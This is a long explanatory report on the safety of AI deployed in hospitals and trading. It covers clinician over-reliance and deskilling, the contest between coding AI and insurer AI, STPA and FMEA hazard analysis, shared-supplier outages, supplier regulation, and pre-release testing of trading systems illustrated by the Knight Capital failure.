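Experience only partly protects clinicians from wrong AI advice. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a pretend AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) also found that senior trainees resisted wrong advice better, in a simulation with only 20 residents. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human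 expert.

These studies show that clinicians are susceptible to over-relying on AI, but they are a poor guide to how much harm this does in practice, because the researchers included many errors. The AI missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 mammograms in the British study, and 12 of the 40 test suggestions in the 2023 experiment were wrong. Results can be quite different in routine use. In MASAI, a randomised trial of 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading found 5.0. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI.

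A calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose a doctor working alone catches 70% of cases, rising to 90% when the AI flags the case and falling to 40% when it does not. If the AI misses a share m of cases, the doctor with AI catches

90% × (1 − m) + 40% × m = 90% − 50% × m

With m at 10%, the doctor catches 85% with the AI, clearly more than alone. At 40%, the doctor catches the same share with or without it. If drift pushed m to 50%, the doctor would catch 65% with the AI, fewer than alone. These numbers are illustrative, and they assume that the cases the AI misses are no harder for the doctor than the others. The danger of over-reliance therefore depends on how often the tool is wrong, which can change after the hospital has become used to it.

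Warnings may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), a preprint, describes a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians saw a note on the advising model's general accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light based on how accurate three other language models judged it to be. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. However, the three other models had no part in making the planted errors. Models trained on similar data may share mistakes, and if all four did, the light could be green beside a wrong recommendation.

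Nobody knows how often over-reliance on AI harms patients. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, explain that hospitals have traditionally learned of many safety problems from patients and families, who usually cannot tell that an AI tool was involved. Staff may not know either, and a report of a missed diagnosis may not mention the tool, so a low count of reported incidents is weak evidence that such harm is rare.

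### Whether clinicians lose their skill

Over-reliance occurs while the AI is running. If clinicians' own skill also declines, the hospital will struggle when the AI stops, for instance during an outage at a shared supplier.

A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* made this worry prominent. Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight polyps on the screen. They compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 endoscopists were experienced. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

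This was an observational study, without a comparison group of centres that never adopted the AI. The season, the mix of patients or some other change at the centres could have contributed to the fall. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for several differences, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. Three months is also too short to show whether a decline lasts.

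*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
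| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group's performance changed significantly between the first phase and the last, and Pedersen and colleagues conclude that they saw no loss of skill. They cite a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline in unaided detection over three years.

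The Norwegian result does not refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval runs from a fall to about 23% up to a rise to about 31%, and the lower end is close to what the Polish study found. The AI had not improved these doctors' detection, so they may have paid it little attention and had little chance to come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase.

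The timing of the unaided procedures also differed. The Polish doctors did theirs while using AI for other patients, and the Norwegian doctors did theirs after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is removed. Eye-tracking research has found that endoscopists' eyes travel less across the screen when AI is highlighting polyps, which may explain the effect. A habit of looking less could develop and wear off quickly, without any loss of underlying ability.

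The Polish comparison is more relevant to a hospital planning its fallback, because an outage comes without warning during routine use, and staff do not have months to readjust. The evidence comes almost entirely from colonoscopy and is too thin to estimate the likely drop in performance. Even so, a hospital cannot safely assume that its staff will work as well during an outage as they did before it introduced the AI, because nobody has established this.

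### Billing AI against claims-review AI

US hospitals use the medical record both to guide care and to claim payment. Staff or software turn its contents into standard codes, which determine the price. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, sorts hospital stays into three levels of severity, so one more diagnosis can move a stay to a higher payment even if the treatment is the same. AI coding tools search notes and laboratory results for such diagnoses. AI scribes, which draft the doctor's notes from a recording of the visit, can also support a higher charge by documenting more. Insurers use software to look for claims they can reduce or refuse.

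Each side's tool can work as intended and still make the dispute more expensive. Suppose ten hospitals each receive $100 million a year from the same insurer. One buys coding software, and its bills rise to $105 million with no change in care. If the insurer recovers the extra $5 million by cutting its rates for all ten by 0.5%, the first hospital still gets $104.5 million, while each of the other nine gets $99.5 million. Those nine now have a reason to buy the software too. Once all ten have it, a total cut of just under 5% returns each to $100 million, minus the cost of the software. A hospital that then gave it up would get about $95 million. These figures are illustrative, and a real insurer might recover only part of the increase.

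Parts of this pattern have already appeared. On 1 October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically lowering many mid- and high-level claims for doctors' visits by one level unless the notes clearly supported the higher code, according to Digital Health Insights. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, which brought hospitals, insurers and developers together in early 2026, reported that insurers were responding to higher coding with across-the-board reductions. TechTarget's *AI arms race leading to prior auth problems, reimbursement cuts* reports that the institute saw no evidence of a lower average cost per claim, although AI had made individual steps cheaper.

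The largest estimates of the cost come from insurers. In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents many US health insurers, estimated that more intensive hospital coding added $942 million in spending between 2023 and 2025. About $653 million of that came from some 55,000 complex cases beyond the number it had expected. An earlier analysis by the association linked $663 million of inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion of outpatient spending to more aggressive, AI-enabled coding, according to CNA's *US insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle*.

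The association's main evidence that patients were not really sicker is a mismatch between diagnosis and treatment. Infobae's *Cómo los hospitales usan IA para diagnosticar y qué hacen las aseguradoras* (2026) reports that hospitals with the fastest growth in coding diagnosed anaemia 38% more often than similar hospitals, but only 16.9% of their anaemia patients received a transfusion, compared with 19.3% at the similar hospitals. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because transfusions were also more common at the fast-growing hospitals, though by a smaller margin than diagnoses. For every 100 anaemia patients at the similar hospitals, about 19 of whom received a transfusion, the fast-growing hospitals would have 138, about 23 of whom received one. Software that finds overlooked cases will mostly find mild ones, and mild anaemia can be a correct diagnosis that needs no transfusion.

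The American Hospital Association replies that patients are older and have more complex illnesses, and that AI helps hospitals record patients' conditions accurately. Companies that sell billing tools blame the payment system rather than AI, as LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*. All of these parties have money at stake.

The rise in the use of higher-paid billing codes is well supported, but it is uncertain how much of it AI caused. TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement* reports that the research company Trilliant Health found a shift towards higher-paid visit codes at six large health systems that had adopted AI scribes. But the use of higher codes was already rising before scribes spread. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled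 Scribing* reports that the share of emergency visits with one of the higher codes rose from 32.5% in 2018 to 39.6% in 2023. It also suggests that doctors may previously have billed for less work than they did.

A study at the University of California, San Francisco compared doctors who adopted AI scribes with doctors who did not. Adopters billed 1.81 more units of work a week (US payment for doctors is based on these units) and saw 0.80 more patients, so some of the extra billing reflected extra care. Insurers denied the same proportion of claims from both groups, though this result comes from a single institution.

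There is less evidence about insurers' use of AI. A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealthcare refused 22.7% of requests for care after hospital discharge in its private Medicare plans in 2022. That figure, often quoted in this dispute, concerns permission for care rather than the coding of bills, and does not by itself show what AI contributed. Hospital executives say every insurer now uses AI to search records for claims to deny. Luke Chalker of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association rejects the comparison and says the contest is one-sided. A survey by Menlo Ventures, which invests in health-care AI, gives him some support. It put health systems' AI spending in 2025 at about $1 billion and insurers' at about $50 million.

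The effects on patients, such as delayed treatment and higher payments on inflated bills, are plausible but largely unmeasured. Diagnoses added for payment may also harm patients' care, because they stay in the record that later doctors and models will use. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health plan to use Medicare claims to separate spending on the extra visits scribes allow from spending due to higher coding.

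## Mapping the connections before deployment

Before a hospital or a fund can test how people and machines will react to a model, it has to identify them. Software diagrams usually show where a model's data come from and where its output goes, but they rarely include the nurse who leaves another patient to answer an alert, or the company that hosts both the alert system and its backup.

Safety engineers widely use two methods to find what such diagrams leave out. With System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from Nancy Leveson's work, they start from the harm they want to prevent and work down to its causes. With failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they start from the parts and list the ways each could fail.

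### STPA in four steps

Leveson developed STPA to catch accidents in which every part works, as well as those in which something breaks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from car ferries in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When the ferries sailed, the cars moved with them, and the devices disabled them as designed. Nobody could drive the rental cars off at the other end, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

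The first step is to list losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome in which the people involved lose something they value and are not willing to give up. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. For the invented hospital, one loss is that a patient dies of a deterioration that staff could have treated. Another is that a different patient is harmed because staff were away answering alerts. The matching hazards are that a deteriorating patient goes more than an hour (an illustrative limit) without a clinician's assessment, and that patients on a ward miss scheduled care.

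The list omits "the alert misses a patient" because that is one possible cause of the first hazard. Leveson and Thomas advise leaving causes out at this stage, since naming one early makes the others easier to overlook. They also advise drawing the system's boundary around what its designers have some control over. The hospital controls the alert's threshold and the staff rota but not how many sick people arrive on a winter evening, so a crowded evening belongs to the worst-case conditions. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint, such as "a clinician must assess every deteriorating patient within an hour".

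In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom and what information comes back. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) breaks each control loop in the diagram into a controller, its actions, the process it controls and the feedback it receives. The controller, whether a person or a program, also has a process model, its current picture of the process. Many accidents happen because that picture is wrong. On the Mars Polar Lander, the sensors registered the vibration of the unfolding legs as a touchdown, and the software then shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

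The hospital's structure has three levels. Managers set the alert's threshold and the rota, the alert calls the response team, and the team and the ward nurses examine and treat the patient. Pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results travel back to the alert through the records system, and managers get a monthly summary. Drawing this structure makes it easy to see that, during a shift, neither the alert nor the managers get any information about how many patients are already waiting for the team.

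The third step is to go through each control action and consider four ways it could be unsafe. For the action "call the response team", the results might be these:

| How the action can be unsafe | Example from the hospital alert |
| --- | --- |
| The controller does not take it when it should | The alert makes no call for a patient who is deteriorating |
| The controller takes it when it does harm | The alert calls the team to a stable patient while a sicker one waits |
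| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The alert calls two hours after the patient's blood results changed |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The alert clears itself after one better reading, before anyone has examined the patient |

A test on past data would often miss the problems in the last two rows, because an alert that came late or vanished early may still count as a correct prediction.

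The fourth step is to work out scenarios in which each unsafe action could happen, or in which a correct action could fail to have its effect. For example, the laboratory feed might stall at 2 a.m. The alert keeps using the evening's results, which were normal, so its process model shows a stable patient. Nobody notices, because the alert is also silent when it is working properly and has nothing to report. This scenario leads to a requirement that the alert display the age of its data, and to a test in which engineers cut the feed on a copy of the system and time how long staff take to notice.

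In another scenario, the alert is correct but nobody comes, perhaps because a nurse has silenced the pager after repeated false alarms or because the team is busy. In the earlier queue calculation, the mean wait for a team already busy 80% of the time was two hours. The hospital would therefore learn, without running the model, that it was breaking its own one-hour constraint before the alert added any calls.

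For the portfolio agent, the main loss is clients' money, and the hazard is that the fund sells faster than willing buyers appear. A £20 million order that can be safe when the agent sells alone can become unsafe when the 49 similar funds sell too. One scenario is the price loop, in which the agent responds to a risk that its own sales partly created. The manager could cap the pace of selling and give the agent feedback on how many buyers remain. But the other 49 funds are outside the boundary because the manager can't control them. STPA leads the manager to plan for their selling but doesn't estimate how much they will sell.

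### How FMEA differs, and when it is enough

According to *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, an FMEA begins with a team from several disciplines, who map each step of the work and predict how it could fail. The team then scores each failure for how likely it is, how easily staff would detect it, and how severe the result would be if they missed it. Teams often multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

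A hospital might score each possible failure from 1 to 10 for likelihood, difficulty of detection and severity, then multiply the three scores. A change in the laboratory's units might score 3, 7 and 8, which gives 168. A flat pager battery might score 5, 2 and 8, which gives 80. The hospital would deal with the units first, even though batteries go flat more often. These scores are illustrative, and real ones are also opinions. According to *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, many published analyses treat the ranking mainly as a qualitative comparison.

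FMEA works less well when parts react to one another. Leveson and Thomas point out that such methods assume that components behave the same alone as they do together, and that no feedback loops connect them. The market's price loop violates both assumptions. A careful FMEA team might list "the response team arrives late" as a failure, but the method would not prompt them to consider whether the alert itself had caused the delay.

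FMEA is probably enough for a laboratory feed, a pager or a server, where the connections are known and run one way, and the concern is that the part will break. It may also be enough for a model whose output nobody acts on. Once people or other machines change what they do in response to the output, the analysis needs STPA or a similar method. A hospital with limited time could do a short STPA first, then an FMEA of the few components that the worst scenarios depend on.

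### What the comparisons found

The strongest claims for STPA come from its developers. Leveson and Thomas write that in all the evaluations they know of, STPA found every scenario the older methods did and many more, at much lower cost. *A system safety approach for tomographic treatment* (2019), a study from Leveson's own university, compared STPA with FMEA on a radiotherapy machine and also favoured STPA, which covered human as well as technical causes.

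Other comparisons are less one-sided. When software engineers applied STPA and FMEA to a car's collision-avoidance system, they found mostly the same types of hazard with each. STPA turned up more software errors and FMEA more component failures, which contradicts the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods do. The radiotherapy review concludes that the two methods focus on different aspects of risk and can identify different causes and remedies. *A system safety approach to assessing risks in the sepsis treatment process*, whose subject is close to the hospital alert, compared STPA with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how normal variations in everyday work can combine, and found that the two had different strengths.

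Work on AI systems is newer and is mostly argument. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) follows Leveson in arguing that an AI system can do harm even when every part works. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) says STPA is a useful addition to traditional methods because AI makes interactions between people and machines more complex.

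*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives a rare figure for effort, taken from a Google pilot on the reliability of its online services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that Google could probably have used to prevent at least four major incidents, had it known of them earlier. That is a good result for the effort if it is right, but the estimate relies on hindsight. Counting hazards on paper is also a weak test of either method, because a longer list doesn't necessarily lead to fewer accidents.

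### Listing common dependencies

A control structure shows who directs what, but it can hide that several of its boxes depend on the same supplier. To find these common dependencies, the analyst can list who provides the model, cloud computing, data feed and record system for each box, and then who supplies those providers. The analyst then does the same for the fallback and looks for names that appear more than once. At the invented hospital, the records supplier might appear three times, as the source of the model, its data and the screen on which nurses read the alert.

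Anything that both the main system and its backup depend on deserves the most attention. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with a system to clear smoke from the cabin if a battery malfunctioned. When one did, the unit that powered this system also shut down.

Suppose, for illustration, that the alert is down on 1% of days and its backup is also down on 1% of days. If the causes are unrelated, both are down on 0.01% of days, or about one day in 27 years. If a shared supplier causes half of each one's outages, both are down on about 0.5% of days, or nearly two days a year.

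Two failures in 2024, neither caused by AI, show how far a shared supplier's failure can reach. On 19 July, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The computers crashed, and technicians had to repair each one by hand. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) estimated the effect on US hospitals by checking over the internet every few hours whether their services responded. The study detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 had a direct role in patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most of the disruptions ended within six hours, but about 8% lasted more than two days.

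CrowdStrike called the study "junk science". In a statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*, the company objected that the researchers had not checked whether the systems ran Windows or its software, and had not allowed for an unrelated outage at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The objection has some force, because the study's method can't separate the effects of the CrowdStrike failure from those of the Azure outage. Still, failures of one type of connection to patient records rose from an average of 6 a day to 128 that day. The cause matters little to a hospital mapping its dependencies, since a widely shared supplier failed in either case. Tully and colleagues also studied mainly hospitals that use Epic's records system, and they did not measure harm to patients.

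The second failure lasted much longer. On 21 February 2024 criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a company that passes claims and payments between US health-care providers and insurers and handles 15 billion transactions a year. The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024) reports a survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals about two and a half weeks later, of which 94% reported financial effects and 74% direct effects on patient care, such as delays in insurers' approval for treatment. Two-thirds said switching to a competitor was difficult or very difficult. Badly affected hospitals may have been more likely to reply, and the association was campaigning for help for its members, so the percentages could be too high, but the attack on a company that treats no patients still disrupted care across the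 country.

The American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need* lists cash reserves, the availability of a second vendor and the degree of reliance on Change Healthcare among the reasons the damage varied among hospitals. A hospital can find out all three in advance.

### Where the rules on critical suppliers stand

Financial regulators have begun to supervise some of these suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communication technology. EU supervisors used those registers to draw up their first list of critical providers, as ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains. The list has 19 companies, according to HSF Kramer's *European Supervisory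 Authorities reveal first CTPPs under DORA*. They include the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and suppliers of financial data such as Bloomberg and the London Stock Exchange Group.

The first annual report on incidents under DORA attributed a third of technology failures to third parties (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, report doubts about how much control supervisors will have over US cloud companies, although DORA's third-party list includes some EU subsidiaries.

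The UK named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as its first critical third parties in July 2026. The Treasury added five more on 17 November, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. These are BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply services such as investment technology and payments. The regulators can gather information, assess resilience and enforce rules only for the services that the financial system depends on, according to the National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

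Both regimes have a gap around AI models. Some of the listed cloud companies also supply models, but none of the UK's nine is a specialist AI developer. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. In July 2026 the EU supervisors set out how they expect financial firms to manage the risks of the most advanced AI models, but Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that their statement places no new legal duties on the models' providers.

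Under both regimes, financial firms are still responsible for managing their own suppliers, so a fund cannot leave a provider off its map just because a regulator supervises it. The lists do help a fund judge how many other firms would be in trouble at the same time, which it cannot see for itself. Both regimes cover only finance, so neither provides a comparable list for hospitals, but hospitals could copy the register without a law requiring it.

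### The connection table

The mapping should produce a table short enough to use during an incident. For each connection that matters, the table needs a measurable warning sign, a limit, an owner and a fallback. The four rows below, two from each invented example, use illustrative limits.

| Connection | Sign of trouble | Limit | Owner | Fallback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert to response team | Longest current wait for the team | 30 minutes | Senior nurse on duty | Silence the alert; nurses score patients on paper charts and call the team for the highest scores |
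| Laboratory to alert | Time since the last result arrived | 20 minutes | Duty manager for clinical systems | Switch the alert off; the laboratory phones urgent results to the wards |
| Agent to market | Agent's share of all trading in a company's shares over ten minutes | 5% | Head of trading | Stop the agent and cancel its open orders; a trader sells in smaller amounts |
| Price feed to agent | Gap between the feed and a second supplier's prices | 0.5% for one minute | Head of market data | Stop the agent; traders get prices from brokers by phone |

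The first limit comes from the STPA constraint, which allows an hour. Setting the limit at 30 minutes leaves the other half hour to act. The other three limits are starting guesses that should be revised after testing. The owner has to be someone who is on duty when the limit is passed and can use the fallback without asking permission, which usually rules out a committee.

The most common fault in such maps is leaving out how other organisations react. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) examines two emergency departments near a group of hospitals that was under attack for a month. Neither department was attacked, yet both received more patients and more ambulances, waits grew, and more people left without being seen. A diagram of computer links would have shown no connection between these departments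 and the attacked hospitals. The fund would make the same mistake if its map stopped at its own broker and left out the other funds with the same limit.

Maps also tend to leave out dependencies beyond the first supplier. On the day of the CrowdStrike failure, some hospitals were affected because local emergency call centres were down, according to the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals*. Fallbacks can have indirect dependencies too. If the laboratory's phones run over the hospital's computer network, the fallback in the second row fails in a network outage, when the wards need it.

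Many fallbacks also don't last long enough. Paper charts may work well for six hours, but *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average downtime after a successful cyberattack on a hospital at more than 24 days. Each row should therefore include how long its fallback can last, which staff can check in a downtime drill. Suppliers also change their model versions, subcontractors and cloud hosts, so a map that was accurate at launch can be wrong a year later. Owners should recheck their rows after every major update.

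## Testing a trading system before it goes live

The limits in the connection table were starting guesses. The fund manager can replace some of them with limits based on evidence by testing the portfolio agent in the order below before it trades at full size. The early steps use old data and cost little. The last two put real money at risk, but they catch faults that don't show up in simulation.

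| Step | What the firm does | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test on past data | Runs the strategy on old prices and adds up the profit or loss | Whether the idea would have made money, and how often the agent would have reached its limits | How the market would have reacted to the orders |
| Replay with simulated orders | Feeds a recorded trading day to the finished software, which trades on a simulated exchange | Coding errors, duplicate orders, mishandled rejections | How other traders would have changed their own orders |
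| Conformance test | Connects the software to the trading venue's test system | Whether the two systems exchange messages correctly | Whether the orders are sensible |
| Message-volume stress | Sends the software far more traffic than on a busy day | Delays, crashes, decisions based on old prices | Whether buyers would still be there on such a day |
| Limited live release | Trades a few shares in small amounts | Real fees, delays and rejections | Effects that appear only at full size or in a crisis |
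| Wider release | Raises the limits in stages and compares costs with the forecast | How costs grow with the firm's own orders | What happens when similar firms sell at the same time |

For the invented agent, ten years of past prices might include 40 days when measured risk passed £2 million (an illustrative figure), most of them in two or three crises. Buyers were probably scarce on those days, so an extra £20 million sale would have moved prices unusually far. The recorded prices are therefore least reliable on those days, which are the most important ones to test.

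A strategy can also do well on past data by luck. If a developer tries 200 worthless versions of a strategy, and each has a 5% chance of looking profitable by accident, about ten will. Developers usually guard against this by keeping the most recent years of data out of development and testing on them only once. A developer who revises the strategy and retests it on those years after every disappointing result will soon fit it to them as well.

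Replaying recorded market data is better for finding broken software than for forecasting profit. The simulated exchange needs a rule for when a sell order is filled, and a common rule fills it if the recorded price reached the order's price. This is a good approximation for small orders but often wrong for large ones, so profit estimates can be unreliable. To find software faults, the firm can cut the price feed during a replay, fill only half an order, or use the kill switch in the middle of a sale and see which orders remain open.

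### Why past prices flatter a strategy

In a simple test on past data, an order for ten shares and an order for ten million get the same price, because the history is fixed. Careful developers deduct an estimate of how far their own order would have moved the price. A common estimate is the square-root rule:

price impact ≈ daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume)

The full rule includes a constant that varies between markets but is usually near 1, so it is 1 in these examples. At a volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%. If ten firms send the same order that day, they trade 10% of the volume together and move the price by 2% × √0.1, or about 0.63%. Each firm faces roughly three times the impact it planned for.

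As an illustration, suppose the strategy earned 0.3% per trade on past data before impact. Deducting an impact of 0.2% leaves a profit of 0.1%, while deducting 0.63% leaves a loss of 0.33%. These deductions are slightly too large, because the early part of an order trades at better prices. If the firm trades steadily, the rule implies that it pays two-thirds of the final impact on average, which changes the results to a profit of 0.17% and a loss of 0.12%.

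A firm cannot see how many other firms will send the same order. Testing on past data may increase that number, because a strategy that did well on widely available price data will look good to every firm that tests it on that data.

The rule has strong support as a description of the average large order, which firms split into pieces and trade over hours or days. In a study of US share orders handled by Citigroup, Almgren and colleagues (2005) found that impact grew with a power of about 0.6 of the order's size, rather than the rule's 0.5. At that power, ten identical orders would have four times the impact of one. Sato and Kanazawa later used eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange data covering every trading account and found a power of 0.5, within statistical error, for individual shares and individual traders. Bucci and colleagues found that US share prices responded mainly to the net total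 of institutional orders, regardless of who sent them, which supports adding the ten firms' orders together.

The average impact is a poor guide to any one order, because 0.2% is small compared with the 2% that the price moves on an ordinary day. If each order takes a day, a firm needs about 400 orders before the average impact is twice its standard error (2%/√400 = 0.1%). The rule is also least reliable in a crisis. It assumes that the market can absorb more when trading is heavy, but in the flash crash of 2010 trading was heavy partly because firms were passing the same contracts back and forth.

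A small live release is a good test of connections, fees and staff procedures, but a poor test of price impact. If the agent starts with £1 million instead of £100 million, its sales are a hundredth of full size and their impact is a tenth. With the impact reduced from 0.2% to 0.02%, the firm would need about 40,000 orders to measure it equally well. Impact becomes measurable as the firm raises the limits, but mistakes also become expensive. At each stage, the firm can use the rule as a rough check. An order four times as large should have about twice the impact, and a much bigger rise is a reason to stop.

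Releasing a trading system in calm months, even at full size, does not test what happens when 50 funds sell together. Researchers try to test this in experiments where many simulated agents trade against one another.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost over $460 million because of a faulty software release. The fullest official account is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

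The fault began years earlier. Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

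In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

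From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled.

Staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to run Power Peg too.

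In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold a net $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. The eventual loss works out to about $10.2 million for each of those minutes. Other investors also traded at distorted prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

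A test on past data would not have caught this failure, because the fault was not in an investment idea. Conformance and volume tests would probably have missed it, since the exchanges accepted the orders and the router handled the traffic. Replaying an order through Power Peg in 2005 would have exposed the broken counter. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the 2012 installation could have found the missed server and prevented the losses. A firm can automate that check by comparing the code on every server before allowing any of them to trade.

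Knight's staged release gave little protection because it limited the number of servers running the new code but not the number of orders. The code had no orders under the exchange's programme to handle until the programme began on 1 August. Limiting the release to a few stocks, with a cap on total shares, would have kept the loss small.

A control on the router's output would have worked even with the wrong code installed. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to any system that could block orders. The positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average, so enforcing the limit automatically would have stopped the router within about a second.

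Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used data from a weekend recovery test to produce live price quotes on the Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem without considering whether its controls could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

### What the EU and US rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), one of the two main sets of binding rules, prescribes tests as well as controls. The UK took a version of it into its own law when it left the EU. The other main set, US Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, concentrates on the controls between a broker and the market.

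| Subject | EU regulation, as adopted | US Rule 15c3-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must comply | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Brokers and dealers with direct access to trading venues |
| Tests before release | Tests in an environment separate from live trading, and a conformance test with the venue | No set list of tests |
| Limits on orders | Limits on the number of securities and venues, on positions, and on the price, value and number of orders | Controls to block erroneous or duplicate orders and those that exceed credit or capital thresholds |
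| Volume stress | Once a year, at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months | No set level |
| Emergency stop | Ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately | No separate kill switch, but controls must block orders past the thresholds |
| Yearly check | Validation report that senior management approves | Review of the controls and certification by the chief executive |

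The US rule does not set out a list of required tests, but the SEC can still use it to penalize firms for poor testing. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had violated the rule partly by lacking procedures for installing new code, and announced a $12 million penalty in its first case under the rule.

EU rules require a trading system to disable an algorithm after it has repeated its strategy a set number of times, until a designated person switches it back on. This control is well suited to Knight's fault. The EU's kill function would have helped less, because it cancels waiting orders but would have left Knight holding billions of dollars of positions from orders already filled. The regulation separately requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading.

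The EU also requires testing methods that ensure an algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading and keeps working in stressed markets. A firm testing alone can only partly show this, because its tests leave out what other funds do at the same time.

The rules also don't cover everyone. The EU testing requirements exempt a system that picks investments but leaves people to place the orders by hand. That probably exempts many current AI agents, since firms mostly use them to support human decisions. Managers licensed under separate EU fund laws mostly fall outside the regulation, and the US rule applies to a fund only through its broker. A broker can block one client's oversized order, but it cannot see matching orders placed through other brokers.

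### Guidance for banks and the exclusion of AI agents

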